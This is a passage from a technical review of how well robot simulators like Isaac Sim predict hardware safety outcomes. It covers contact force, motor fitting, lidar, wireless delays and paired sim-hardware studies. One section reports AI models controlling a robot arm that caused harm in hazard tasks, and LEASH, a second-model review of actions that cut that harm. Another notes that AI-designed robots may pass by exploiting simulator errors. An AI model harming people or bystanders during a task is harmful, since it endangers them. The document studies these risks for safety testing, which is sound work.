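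The engine also simplifies shapes, often to a convex hull, the shape that a tight wrapping would give an object. NVIDIA limits hulls on the graphics processor to 64 corners and 64 faces. A hull around a table fills the space between its legs, but the simulated lidar works from the visible model and detects open space there, so a low vehicle drives in and hits an invisible block. Engineers can avoid this false alarm by building the table from several convex pieces, though this slows the simulation somewhat.

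NVIDIA lists other limitations that could reverse a test result. Soft bodies have no static friction, so a simulated sack may slide off a tilted platform that would hold a real one. Soft bodies also don't work with the conveyor-belt feature and can fall through a belt. Joint friction can differ between PhysX's two solvers, so switching solvers may change how quickly a robot arm stops.

### Driving and stopping

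*Integration of the TIAGo Robot into Isaac Sim with Mecanum Drive Modeling* (Schoenbach, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) compares a wheeled robot with its copy in Isaac Sim. The robot's wheels have angled rollers that let it drive sideways. Both versions received the same four-second commands at 20 speeds of up to 1 metre per second, and a tracker measured how far the real robot travelled. The real and simulated distances differed by an average of 8.2% for forward driving and 4.6% for sideways driving. A simpler model that set the robot's speed directly, without modelling the wheels, had slightly smaller differences of 7.4% and 3.9% and used a sixth as many physics steps per second.

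An error of 8% could matter at the warehouse crossing. Suppose B's positions arrive 0.3 seconds late, so B is 3.05 metres away when A reads 3.5. B reaches the shared square after 2.03 seconds and A leaves it after 2, so the simulated test passes with about five centimetres to spare. If the real A is 8% slower, it needs almost 2.2 seconds and the vehicles collide. Schoenbach and colleagues report the size of the error but not its direction. If the real vehicle were faster than the simulated one, the test would give false alarms instead.

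The robot in these tests had no feedback about its position. Navigation software would correct much of the error on a long route but would have little time to do so in a two-second crossing.

Some programs leave enough margin to stay safe despite such errors. In *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024), a small vehicle followed another that braked, slowed down or stood still, with ten hardware trials of each case. The vehicles' accelerations differed from those in simulation, but the follower still kept a safe distance.

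### How hard a robot hits

Safety rules for robots that work beside people limit contact force, so a test oracle might need to check how hard a robot hits as well as whether it hits. Physical impacts vary widely, even in a repeated test. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), a robot arm struck a measuring device 60 times at 0.4 metres per second. The average force was 98 newtons, with a standard deviation of 44, against a limit of 140. The robot would pass in a simulation that returned only the average force, although about one impact in six would exceed the limit if the forces followed a bell curve. The researchers attribute the spread to small differences in where the arm struck the device and when the stop command took effect.

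Collision force also depends on the arm's position. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that the force could more than double between positions within the same arm's reach, at the same speed. The simple formula in the safety specification sometimes overestimated the force and sometimes underestimated it.

Simulated forces also contain errors. *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026) compared the same three taps by a robot finger in MuJoCo and on hardware, and the forces typically differed by 5.3 newtons. Soft materials are even harder to simulate. In foam tests by Wang and colleagues, Isaac Sim's errors were 11 to 26 times the normal variation. Human tissue is also soft, so simulated contact with people may be inaccurate too.

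Measurements can improve a soft-contact model for the body parts they cover. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) describes a robot that pushed on a medical manikin's forearm and abdomen to measure force against indentation, and a simulation fitted to the resulting curves. The simulation reused the forearm's values for the upper arm, which was not measured.

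An older NVIDIA list, *Omniverse™ Physics and PhysX SDK Limitations*, marks the force sensors on robot links for removal because they often gave implausible values. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that converts contact forces into damage in a simulator built on NVIDIA's software. The user sets the force at which damage begins, so a fragile object can pass or fail depending on that setting.

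Isaac Sim is much better suited to showing that a vehicle touches a person than to predicting whether the contact stays within a force limit. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports 2,250 measured collisions with three robots and calls measurements at the actual workplace "indispensable".

### Motors and system identification

A simulated motor usually acts like a spring and a damper that pull a joint towards its target:

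torque = stiffness × (target position − position) + damping × (target speed − speed)

The simulator caps the torque at a maximum. For a driven wheel, the stiffness is zero and only the speed term matters.

Real motors do not follow this formula exactly. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists loose play between gears (backlash), static friction, slow response and a loss of torque at high speed. Hidden control loops and safety filters in the manufacturer's software can dominate how a motor behaves, according to *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026). If a filter softens sudden braking commands and the simulator leaves it out, the simulated vehicle stops too soon and the test may miss a collision.

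System identification means fitting a simulator's parameters to recordings of the physical robot. Engineers send both versions the same commands and choose the parameters that minimise

sum over all time steps of (recorded position − simulated position)²

*REALM* (2025) fitted the friction and armature of each joint in a seven-jointed arm in Isaac Sim, 14 values in all. Armature is the apparent inertia that the motor adds. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes tests in Isaac Sim that use sudden steps, slow ramps and oscillations of rising frequency as commands, since each brings out a different part of a motor's response.

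According to NVIDIA's release notes, Isaac Sim 6.2 has a tool that can replay a recorded motion with the original simulation parameters and again with parameters fitted to the physical robot, so engineers can see whether the fit brought the simulation closer to the robot. The tool can also estimate the lag between a command and the response, and write the fitted values back into the scene file. The replay is more convincing if the recording was not used for the fit.

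Even a good replay covers only the kind of motion in the recording. A vehicle that brakes gently at 1 metre per second squared needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.1. Its recordings therefore look the same on a floor with a coefficient of 0.3 as on one with 0.6, although an emergency stop may take twice the distance on the more slippery floor. For the same reason, *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) measures floor friction using controlled manoeuvres that make the wheels slip.

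A simulator can also match a measurement because two errors cancel out. Suppose a real vehicle waits 0.1 seconds and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, while the simulator has no delay. From 0.5 metres per second, the vehicle stops in 0.11 metres, and the simulator can match that by braking at 1.1 metres per second squared. From 1.5 metres per second, the simulator predicts a stop in 1.01 metres, but the vehicle needs only 0.71, so the test produces false alarms. If the engineers fit the simulator at the higher speed and test at the lower one, it predicts 0.08 metres instead of 0.11 and may miss a collision.

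Schoenbach and colleagues fitted their model to starts from rest. When the robot had to turn a square corner without stopping, the simulated robot changed direction much more gradually than the real one. In an avoidance manoeuvre, that difference could determine whether the robot clears an obstacle.

Engineers need recordings of hard stops and swerves, with and without a load, and they can't rely on the wheel sensors alone. In *Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers in Differential-Drive Mobile Robots* (2026), the wheel sensors' errors grew when the robot reversed its wheels and spun, while a cheap gyroscope's errors stayed fairly stable. A model fitted to the wheel sensors' data would reproduce the wrong motion in the manoeuvres that matter most for safety.

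Tuning a simulator can reduce its error without making its physics more accurate. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025), adjusting the friction settings in MuJoCo made a four-legged robot follow its commands more closely, but only by giving its feet an unrealistic grip. A model that fits well can also leave out some physical effects. In *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025), fitting joint friction and delay greatly reduced the sim-to-real gap for a wheeled humanoid, but large torque errors remained, partly because the model had no backlash.

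### What lidar and cameras register

A real lidar sends out laser pulses and calculates distance from the time each takes to return. Isaac Sim instead traces the path of each beam through the scene. According to NVIDIA's *Non-Visual Materials*, how a surface reflects the beam depends on a separate label in the scene file, such as "asphalt", rather than on the surface's appearance. A jacket that looks black on screen therefore reflects the simulated beam as a dark material would only if someone labels it that way.

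Giving simulated workers a default surface could hide a serious hazard. In *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a real lidar failed to detect parts of people in dark clothes, even close to the robot. It registered one participant's reflective vest but not the black cotton underneath. A simulated worker with a default surface would be fully visible to the lidar, so the vehicle would stop in the test but might not stop for a real worker in dark clothes.

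A lidar beam may pass through glass, so the robot detects no obstacle, or it may bounce off and hit something else, which then appears to be behind the glass. The return from the glass itself is strongest when the beam hits it squarely and fades quickly at an angle, according to *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization* (2024). A vehicle driving along a glass wall may therefore miss it. A polished floor can also reflect the beam, making a shelf appear below the ground.

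Sources disagree on how well Isaac Sim's lidar handles transparent and reflective surfaces. NVIDIA's *RTX Sensors* states that it can model returns from both, and *NIDAR* (2026) states that Isaac Sim simulates lost returns on transparent objects. But in the NVIDIA forum thread *Isaac sim 6.0 What are the functions of the RTX Sensor?*, the user Julie_A found that every lidar point lay on the object's surface, even for glass and mirrors. NVIDIA's staff first replied that this "seems to be a bug", later suggested allowing more returns per beam, and closed the thread without a solution. They also warned that changes to these materials may take effect only after the user saves and reloads the scene. Testers can check their own version by putting a pane of glass in front of a shelf and seeing where the points fall. If they all lie on the glass, a vehicle that stops safely in simulation may drive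 through a real glass door.

Simulators can reproduce mirror reflections with extra work. *MirrorGuard* (2026) added reflections to the driving simulator CARLA and compared them with those from a real mirror in the same scene. Half of the real points around the false image lay within 6 centimetres of a simulated point, which is close enough to test whether a vehicle brakes for an object that isn't there.

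The robot's own body can also cause errors. *Omni-Perception* (2025) compares a scan from a lidar on a humanoid robot with one from Isaac Sim's standard sensor. The robot's body blocked part of the real scan but not the simulated one. A vehicle carrying a tall load could have the same blind spot, and a simulated test that left out the blind spot would miss a collision with somebody standing in it.

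In a laboratory test for *VisionSIM* (2026), a reflective stop sign overloaded a lidar, causing errors in the measured distance and false points around the sign. Safety vests and warehouse markers use similar material. Dust can reflect a lidar beam before it reaches the object behind, so a vehicle may brake for a dust cloud or fail to detect a person through it. Aljalbout and colleagues list lens flare, colour fringes and the distortion of fast-moving objects among the camera effects that simulators leave out. A person walking past a bright loading door may be impossible to make out in a real camera image, even if they are clearly visible in the simulated one.

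When several robots work together, one robot's laser can reach another's sensor. *Robo3D* (2023) imitates this interference by moving randomly chosen points, which does not reproduce how the interference depends on the sensors' positions. Measurements suggest the problem is moderate. *ShanghaiTech Mapping Robot is All You Need* (2024) reports a test of lidars and depth cameras in front of a wall, first separately and then together. Two lidar models produced false points behind the wall or below the floor, but all the sensors still detected the real objects. *Recovering Parametric Scenes from Very Few Time-of-Flight Pixels* (2025) reports interference about 25% of the time when nine small distance sensors were aimed at one spot. Leaving interference out of a simulation seems more likely to hide needless stops than collisions, although needless stops can block a fleet.

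### Messages over a wireless network

Isaac Sim models radio waves for radar, but NVIDIA's documentation describes no model of a wireless network. NVIDIA's list of ROS 2 tutorials includes one on quality-of-service settings, which determine, for example, whether ROS 2 resends a lost message. Testers cannot observe the effect of those settings if no messages are lost during the test. When all the programs run on one computer, a short message usually arrives in less than a millisecond.

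On Wi-Fi, the robots share a channel and some packets get lost. A position fits in one packet, but a 512-kilobyte image or point cloud needs about 350. If the network loses 1% of packets at random, all 350 arrive on the first attempt only 3% of the time (0.99³⁵⁰). Otherwise the sender has to resend the missing packets. *Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems* (2025) tests messages of up to this size at loss rates of 1% and 20%.

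Short messages can be late too. Suppose the network loses 20% of packets and the sender retries every 0.1 seconds. A position is at least half a second late if five attempts fail in a row, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If B sends ten positions a second, this happens about every five minutes, and with reliable delivery the newer positions wait behind the missing one. *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) gives a fuller calculation of such delays and checks it in 270 scenarios. Engineers could use this calculation to choose the delays for the relay at the crossing, but real losses often come in bursts, which make long delays more common.

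Adding robots increases network traffic, including the messages ROS 2 programs use to find each other. In field tests described in *Designing for Distributed Heterogeneous Modularity* (2025), ROS 2's default transport was unreliable with more than four robots, even though they had a dedicated Wi-Fi 7 network and sent only basic state information. Some delays affected the whole network. Switching to Zenoh, a different transport, solved most of the problem, but a short stutter at start-up remained. OTTO Motors runs more than 100 vehicles with ROS 2, so four robots is not a general limit. The result still shows that a team can pass every test on one computer and then have several robots lose contact at once when deployed.

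Engineers can include the network by connecting Isaac Sim to a network simulator such as the open-source ns-3. The two programs take turns:

1. Isaac Sim moves the robots for 10 milliseconds, say, and passes their positions to the network simulator.
2. The robots' software sends its messages to the network simulator instead of directly to the other robots.
3. The network simulator works out the signal strength and which robots are competing for the channel, and from these when each packet arrives, if at all.
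4. The messages that are due go to the receiving robots, and the next 10 milliseconds begin.

Unlike a fixed delay, a network simulator slows messages when many robots crowd around the crossing, which is also when late position updates are most dangerous. The network simulator, Isaac Sim and the robots' software must all use the same simulated clock. Metal shelves block and reflect radio waves, so the engineers need signal measurements from the actual building to check the network model.

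### Simulated people

Isaac Sim's human characters follow commands, such as walking to a point. Users can send new commands while a simulation is running, according to NVIDIA's *Isaac Sim Configuration*. Since version 6.0, Isaac Sim can also turn a written scenario into a behaviour tree, a set of rules for what each character does next. NVIDIA documents how to control these characters but not how closely their reactions to robots match the recorded reactions of real workers.

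The difference can easily reverse a test result. Suppose vehicle A detects a person one metre ahead while driving at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If the person stands still, A stops 29 centimetres short. If the person keeps walking towards A at 1.4 metres per second while looking at a phone, A hits them at almost 1 metre per second. This collision would not appear in a simulation where workers always stop for robots. Simulated workers who never react would cause false alarms, because most people would step aside if they saw the vehicle in time.

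Testers can look for hazards with an imperfect model of human behaviour. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), simulated workers served as opponents whose actions could expose dangerous situations. Such a search can find a dangerous case, such as a worker using a phone, but it cannot estimate how often real workers would behave that way. To estimate that, engineers need recordings of people around the actual robots, and people's behaviour may change as they get used to the machines.

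### Varying what the model contains

Domain randomisation means varying friction, mass, lighting and delays from run to run. Developers use it in training, and it is also useful in safety tests. If the floor's friction coefficient could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, engineers can test the whole range and find the value at which the vehicle starts to collide.

Critics object that varying a model's parameters cannot add an effect that the model lacks. If the simulated lidar detects glass every time, no choice of friction or lighting will make the vehicle drive into a glass door. NVIDIA's *Sim-to-Real Strategy 4*, a lesson in a training course, makes a similar point about motors, noting that domain randomisation and the other methods taught earlier in the course had not dealt with errors in how motors respond. The lesson advises measuring each joint's error, then adjusting parameters where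 the error is small and training a neural network to imitate the real motor where it is large.

Randomisation can sometimes imitate an effect that the simulator lacks. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training with a rough mesh for the tyres worked better on the real robot than training with a smooth ring, although the ring was closer to the true shape. The researchers suspect that the mesh added some noise to the ground contact and made the policy more robust. In a safety test, however, the simulated part has to fail in the same way as the real one. Suppose 50 laser beams hit a glass door, and the simulator deletes each point independently with a probability of 30%. Some points will almost certainly remain, so the vehicle sees the door. When the beams hit real glass at a shallow angle, all 50 points can be missing in scan after scan. To test for that,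 engineers have to delete the whole door from the scan.

A neural network trained on recordings can include effects that nobody explicitly modeled, such as backlash. NVIDIA's example used eight hours of recordings from one small robot arm. Like any fitted model, the network may be wrong for movements missing from its recordings, so engineers need to include emergency stops in the recordings before using the network to test them.

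## The same tests run in simulation and on hardware

Finding out how often a simulator correctly predicts whether a scenario is safe requires running whole scenarios both in simulation and on hardware. Measuring the simulator's parts separately is not enough. Few researchers have run these paired tests with a safety oracle, and fewer still have included scenarios that passed in simulation, so counts of the failures that simulation missed are rare.

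### A rover with disturbed camera images

The most complete count comes from a single small wheeled robot. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) tested a LeoRover that follows a track marked with coloured tape. A neural network turns each image from the front camera into a speed and a turning rate, which ROS software passes to the wheels. The researchers disturbed the images by adding random noise to up to ten small circular patches, which together covered less than a tenth of the picture. Each disturbance is one arrangement of patches applied to every image, like dirt on a lens.

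A search program produced 600 disturbances by looking for arrangements that changed the network's steering as much as possible on 51 recorded images while altering few pixels. The researchers ran the disturbances in the LeoRover's Gazebo simulator and chose 60 to test on the physical robot. Thirty of these had driven the simulated rover off the track, ten quickly, ten after an intermediate time and ten late. The other 30, which ranged from small to large, had not.

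The researchers ran each disturbance once on the physical rover and twice in simulation, because the simulator does not reproduce a run exactly. They compared each simulated run with the corresponding hardware run, for a total of 120 comparisons.

| | Left the track on hardware | Stayed on the track on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Left the track in simulation** | 58 | 3 |
| **Stayed on the track in simulation** | 28 | 31 |

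Precision was 58/61, or 0.95, and recall was 58/86, or 0.67. Sohail and colleagues conclude that simulation is useful for choosing which disturbances to try on the robot but cannot rule out a physical failure.

The bottom row of the table shows that a simulated pass was followed by a hardware pass in only 31 of 59 comparisons, or 53%. This is partly because the disturbances were so harmful that the physical rover stayed on the track in only 28% of all comparisons. A simulated pass therefore gave some information about how the hardware would perform, but not nearly enough to justify releasing a robot.

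The high precision is consistent with the idea that failures in the robot's own software should transfer well. The same network drove both rovers, and the search targeted weaknesses in that network rather than crashes in Gazebo, so it could not exploit errors in Gazebo's physics. A search that minimises the simulated distance between two vehicles can exploit such errors, so its precision might well be lower.

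The low recall is harder to interpret because the two tracks had different shapes. The simulated one was a large oval with long straights, and the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether the results would carry over to another layout, and they use the difference to explain why the physical rover usually left the track sooner. The difference could also explain some of the 28 missed failures, since a disturbance that changes the steering slightly may be harmless on a long straight but not in a tight bend. They attribute those failures to sensor noise, friction, lighting and other effects missing from the simulator, but the experiment cannot separate these effects from that of the track's shape, so recall might have been higher with matching tracks.

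The test oracles differed too. In simulation, a run failed when the rover's centre was too far from the middle of the road. On hardware, it failed when both front wheels had crossed the line and the camera could no longer see it. The same motion could therefore fail in simulation and pass on hardware if the rover strayed briefly but kept the line in view.

The 120 comparisons are not independent, because each hardware run counts twice. The 86 physical failures come from 43 disturbances, so the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Precision is based on about 30 disturbances with one or two false alarms, so it could be as low as about 0.8.

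The same double counting seems to affect a result about timing. Disturbances that led to early failure in simulation also tended to do so on hardware, with a correlation of 0.617. The published p-value, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, corresponds to 58 independent data points, but the researchers report only 27 disturbances that led to failure in both settings. With 27 points, the p-value is about 0.0006, which is still good evidence that the failures came in roughly the same order in simulation as on hardware.

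### How the choice of tests changes precision and recall

In the LeoRover tests, 72% of the disturbances caused a physical failure, because a search had picked them to be harmful. Few fleets would ever reach the floor with such a failure rate. If a share f of all tests truly fail on hardware, then

precision = recall × f / [recall × f + false-alarm rate × (1 − f)]

Of the 34 tests that passed on hardware, 3 failed in simulation, a false-alarm rate of 8.8%. Suppose a simulator has the same recall and false-alarm rate, but only 1% of tests fail on hardware. Out of 10,000 tests, 100 fail on hardware, and 67 of those also fail in simulation. The other 9,900 pass on hardware, but about 874 of them fail in simulation. Only 67 of the 941 simulated failures are real, so precision falls from 95% to about 7%. Engineers would rerun an average of 14 simulated failures to find one that also happens on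 the robot.

Simulated passes look more reliable in this setting. Of the 9,059 tests that pass in simulation, 33 (0.36%) fail on hardware, compared with 1% of all tests. A company that quoted the precision of 0.95 for its everyday tests would misjudge how well both simulated failures and simulated passes predict hardware results. The error rates might also change, because ordinary scenarios may be easier or harder to simulate than noisy images.

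Recall depends on how the engineers choose the tests for hardware. Suppose they run 10,000 random crossings of vehicles A and B in Isaac Sim, and 200 of them end in a collision. They pick 30 of the collisions and 30 of the passes at random and repeat them with real vehicles fitted with soft bumpers. Of the simulated collisions, 27 recur. Of the simulated passes, one ends in a collision. Counting these results directly gives a recall of 27/28, or 0.96. But each tested pass stands for far more scenarios than each tested collision does:

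real failure rate ≈ 0.02 × 27/30 + 0.98 × 1/30 = 0.018 + 0.033 = 0.051

The simulator predicted 0.018 of that 0.051, so recall is about 0.36. Even if all 30 of the simulated passes had passed on hardware, up to about 10% of simulated passes could still be failures that the simulator missed, and recall could be as low as 0.16.

Sohail and colleagues also tested equal numbers of simulated failures and passes, although a median of 70% of the disturbances from their search failed in simulation. If their sample had had that mix, and the hardware failure rate in each group had stayed the same, recall would have been about 0.82 instead of 0.67. The recall of 0.67 therefore depends on how they selected the tests as well as on how well Gazebo predicted hardware failures.

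With these results, the unweighted correction of a large simulated sample would have saved no hardware runs. Across the 120 comparisons, the difference between the hardware and simulated scores has a variance of about 0.215, while the hardware score alone has a variance of 0.203. Even with unlimited simulation, the corrected estimate would therefore have been slightly less precise than one from the hardware runs alone.

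The weighted version would have been more precise. The correlation between the two scores is 0.53, so with the best weight, 60 hardware runs and 540 further simulated runs would give about the same precision as 80 hardware runs alone. This calculation assumes the 60 disturbances were a random sample, which they were not.

### When designs change until they pass

Sohail and colleagues tested a finished network, but developers often keep changing a robot until it passes its simulated tests, which makes a pass weaker evidence. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. AI agents designed small motorised robots from brick-compatible parts to cross ten kinds of obstacle, such as a ramp, a gap or a seesaw. The agents revised each design in the MuJoCo simulator until it passed or their budget ran out. The researchers then built the passing designs by hand and filmed 461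 runs on a physical copy of the course, each paired with its simulation.

The first version of the simulator relied on public data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in it, but none of them crossed the real course in 44 attempts. Tyres gripped less than in the simulator, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh. Selecting designs that pass in a simulator will favour those that depend on its errors, which may be why all fifteen failed.

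An AI agent then improved the simulator by asking the researchers for simple bench tests and adjusting the physics until simulated runs matched the films. One bench test showed that a friction pin holds 4.5 newton-millimetres of torque, not the assumed 24.5. The improved simulator correctly predicted 35 of 38 labelled runs, including nine of ten that the agent had not used for fitting.

The agents then designed new robots in the improved simulator. Of the 86 designs that passed there, 57 (66%) crossed the real course, a lower rate than the earlier nine out of ten would suggest. The share fell from 77% at the easiest level to 42% at the hardest. The agents had again searched for designs that passed, so some may have passed because of errors that remained in the simulator.

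The rule for passing on hardware was also generous, since a design had to reach the goal in only one of up to three attempts. A safety tester would fail a vehicle that hit somebody even once in three attempts.

Hardware failures were very useful for repairing designs. The agents received videos of 18 designs that had failed at the two easier levels and could change both the design and their copy of the simulator. After one round, five of the 18 still failed, and the share of successful designs at those levels rose from 73% to 93%. The revised designs faced the same obstacles as before, so these results don't measure how well the simulator would predict new failures.

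A fleet's developers can run into the same problem without automatic design. If they repair the planner after each simulated collision and stop when all 1,100 crossing scenarios pass, they have partly fitted the planner to the simulator. Scenarios held back until the end would give a fairer result, and physical tests not used in the repairs would give a fairer one still.

Apart from the runs used to fit and check the simulator, Nehme and colleagues built only designs that had passed, so their results give no general rate of false alarms, meaning rejected designs that would have worked.

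Li and colleagues collect some smaller comparisons for robot programs written by AI. With the Agentic RSR system, programs solved ten tasks in reconstructed scenes and eight of those tasks on the real robot. With ReSkill, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 physical ones.

The ReSkill totals, though they look close, limit how many physical failures the simulation can have predicted. Eight trials failed in simulation and 18 failed on hardware. If each simulated trial was matched with a physical one, the simulation could have predicted anywhere from none to eight of the 18 physical failures, for a maximum recall of 0.44.

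Other tests done off the robot can also mislead. Li and colleagues describe a robotic endoscope whose control software had appeared sound when researchers replayed recorded data. In physical trials, all 16 attempted insertions ended in an emergency stop before completion.

### Tests with people nearby

Researchers can rarely let a robot hurt somebody to check a simulated result. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, dealt with this by comparing three sources of evidence about a robot called BERT 2, which hands objects to a person:

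- a mathematical model, in which a program called PRISM checks every possible sequence of events and calculates how likely the robot is to meet a requirement
- a simulation in ROS and Gazebo, with the robot's real code and a simulated co-worker
- experiments with the physical robot in a laboratory

When the three disagreed about a requirement, the researchers looked for the mistake, corrected it and tried again until all three agreed. The mistake might be in the simulator, the mathematical model or the wording of the requirement. An ordinary paired test would miss a badly worded requirement if both settings used it.

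Agreement reached in this way is weaker evidence than agreement at the first attempt, because it may show only that the adjustments worked. Engineers need new experiments with different objects or people to learn whether the simulator can predict anything.

A much more recent benchmark, RoboRisk, has a simulated half and a physical half. In *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose AI models such as GPT-6 Astra control a robot arm directly. The tasks contain hazards, such as a laptop in the path of a full cup or a cat that jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. The oracle counts potential harm as well as actual harm, so carrying a knife over somebody's hand is a failure even if the knife stays in the gripper. The paper also tests LEASH, a set of checks in which a second model reviews the task, each action and each irreversible step.

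Three models went through both halves:

| Model | Harm in simulation | Harm on hardware | Simulation with LEASH | Hardware with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 2 of 13 | 0% | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 5 of 13 | 1.5% | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 2 of 13 | 5.8% | 0 of 13 |

In both the simulated and physical halves, GPT-6.1 Sol was the most dangerous of the three without LEASH, and the results favoured adding the checks. The comparison can't support much more than that. The simulated half has 92 tasks in MuJoCo with one kind of arm, and the physical half has 13 tasks with another, so the runs are not paired. The largest difference could also be due to chance. If GPT-6.1 Sol's true harm rate on hardware were 18.5%, five or more of 13 runs would still be harmful about one time in 13. The 13 clean runs with LEASH are also compatible with a true harm rate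 of about 20%.

The models also behaved differently around people in simulation than on hardware. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined a task because a person was present. On the physical robot, these two models and two others never succeeded in moving a cleaver around a hand or handing over a small knife, and in many attempts they did not start. The researchers call this the Human-Presence Gap. A harmful handover in simulation might therefore be a false alarm, because the physical robot would never attempt it. Safe handovers in simulation are not reliable evidence either, since the robot may behave quite differently near a real person.

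The researchers excluded GPT-6 Luna from the physical tests to protect the robot and its operators, because it moved the arm very unpredictably in early trials. This was clearly right, but the model had caused harm in 61% of simulated runs without LEASH, so the physical results leave out what was probably one of the worst cases. Engineers testing robot teams should likewise refuse to repeat the most violent simulated collisions on hardware, but this will bias their physical results in the same way. They can reduce the bias by using slower vehicles, foam obstacles or dummies, but then the physical scenario no longer quite matches the simulated one.

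### Simulators learned from video

Some simulators use a video model instead of calculating forces. The model learns from recordings what usually happens next and generates the images a robot's cameras would produce. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts the company's Veo 2 video model to a two-armed robot with four cameras. The robot's policy outputs a series of arm positions, the video model generates the images that should follow, and the policy uses those images to choose its next movements. A person then watches the eight-second video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

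This can save a lot of work, because a conventional simulator requires a model of every object and its physical properties, and soft objects and people are especially hard to model. Here the researchers could photograph a real table and have an image editor add an object or change the background.

They checked the results in more than 1,600 physical trials. In familiar scenes, the video model accurately ranked eight versions of the policy by success rate. It also predicted which changes to a scene would lower the success rate most. New objects to pick up had the largest effect, followed by new backgrounds, while extra objects lying around had the smallest. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across these changes was 0.86, but the predicted rates were too low on average.

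Hardware experiments provided much less support for the safety tests. The researchers used an AI model to invent scenes with a hazard that the robot could avoid only by understanding both the image and the instruction. In one video, a person's hand is near a red block, and the robot touches the hand when told to grab the block quickly. In another, the robot closes a laptop while a pair of scissors is lying on it. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props, and the physical robot made the same mistakes.

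Those examples show that some of the simulated failures also occur on hardware. The report does not give the number of failures the team tried to reproduce, or describe repeating scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely, so the precision and recall of the safety tests are unknown. They cannot be calculated from the 1,600 trials, which measured whether the robot completed its task. In SafeVLA-Bench, a simulated benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, policies with success rates above 90% were still unsafe in 18 to 28% of runs.

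Video models also make mistakes that a physics engine would not. In one of the team's examples, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. Similar errors in a simulated warehouse would make the test report a collision with a pallet that was never there, or miss a collision with one that had disappeared.

A robot team would be even harder to simulate this way. If vehicle A's camera shows vehicle B three metres away, B's camera has to show A at the same distance, and the two views must stay consistent as both vehicles move. Messages between the vehicles do not appear in any image, so a separate program would have to simulate them. Eight seconds is long enough for two vehicles to meet at a crossing, but a deadlock may take minutes to develop.

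### What happens with teams

The largest set of paired simulation and hardware runs with robot teams measures performance, not safety. In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) collected 1,021 control programs from seven earlier studies of swarms of e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots that can sense obstacles, the floor, light and nearby robots. The 45 missions included gathering in one place and collecting items. The researchers repeated each of the 1,385 physical runs in the ARGoS simulator from the same starting positions.

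ARGoS was also the simulator in which design software had produced most of the programs, and its predictions were poor. The researchers measured the error as

error = [(predicted performance − real performance) / real performance]²

The median relative error was 1.0, so a typical prediction was off by as much as the real score itself. Across 43,520 pairs of programs, the simulator correctly predicted which would do better on real robots 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

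The error depended heavily on the type of program. Neural networks that an evolutionary algorithm had tuned in simulation had a median error of almost 26, so the simulator typically predicted about six times the real performance. The median error was 0.1 for programs that combined ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards a light, according to simple rules, and 0.08 for programs by human designers. All three groups used the same robots and simulator, so no single accuracy figure for ARGoS would have described them all.

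Ligot and Birattari then reran the programs in a second version of the simulator, which differed from the one the design software had used. The median error fell from 1.0 to 0.26, and the share of correct choices between two programs rose from 47% to 54%. When they used the second version to design new programs, these did no better on real robots than programs designed in the first version, which suggests that the second version was no closer to reality. It seems to predict better because the original programs had not adapted to its particular errors. RoboBuilder's designs had a similar problem.

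Engineers can therefore check simulated passes as well as failures by rerunning tests with varied settings, especially after tuning a planner in Isaac Sim. Averaging over several versions helped Ligot and Birattari, but using more than about 30 brought no further improvement. Even the best version was right only slightly more than half the time, so the check can expose fragile software but cannot replace tests on real robots.

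None of this measures how well simulation predicts collisions, because the number of items a swarm gathers doesn't show how often its robots collide. Contact between e-pucks is also of little concern because they are so small, whereas it is the main concern with warehouse vehicles.

A smaller study, *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), shows a difference that can appear only when robots meet. Its TurtleBot 4 robots had a built-in protection layer that the simulation lacked, so on hardware they slowed down, turned away or stopped farther from each other than in simulation. This had no significant effect on performance in missions where the robots seldom met. In a mission that depended on controlling speed, the physical robots did better than the simulated ones.

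If the simulation leaves out a protection layer that the real robots have, a safety test could report collisions that the real robots would prevent. It could also miss some standstills, because two real robots that each stop for the other may never get past. A test with one robot would reveal neither problem, so good agreement between simulation and hardware for one robot does not show that the simulation will be as accurate for ten.

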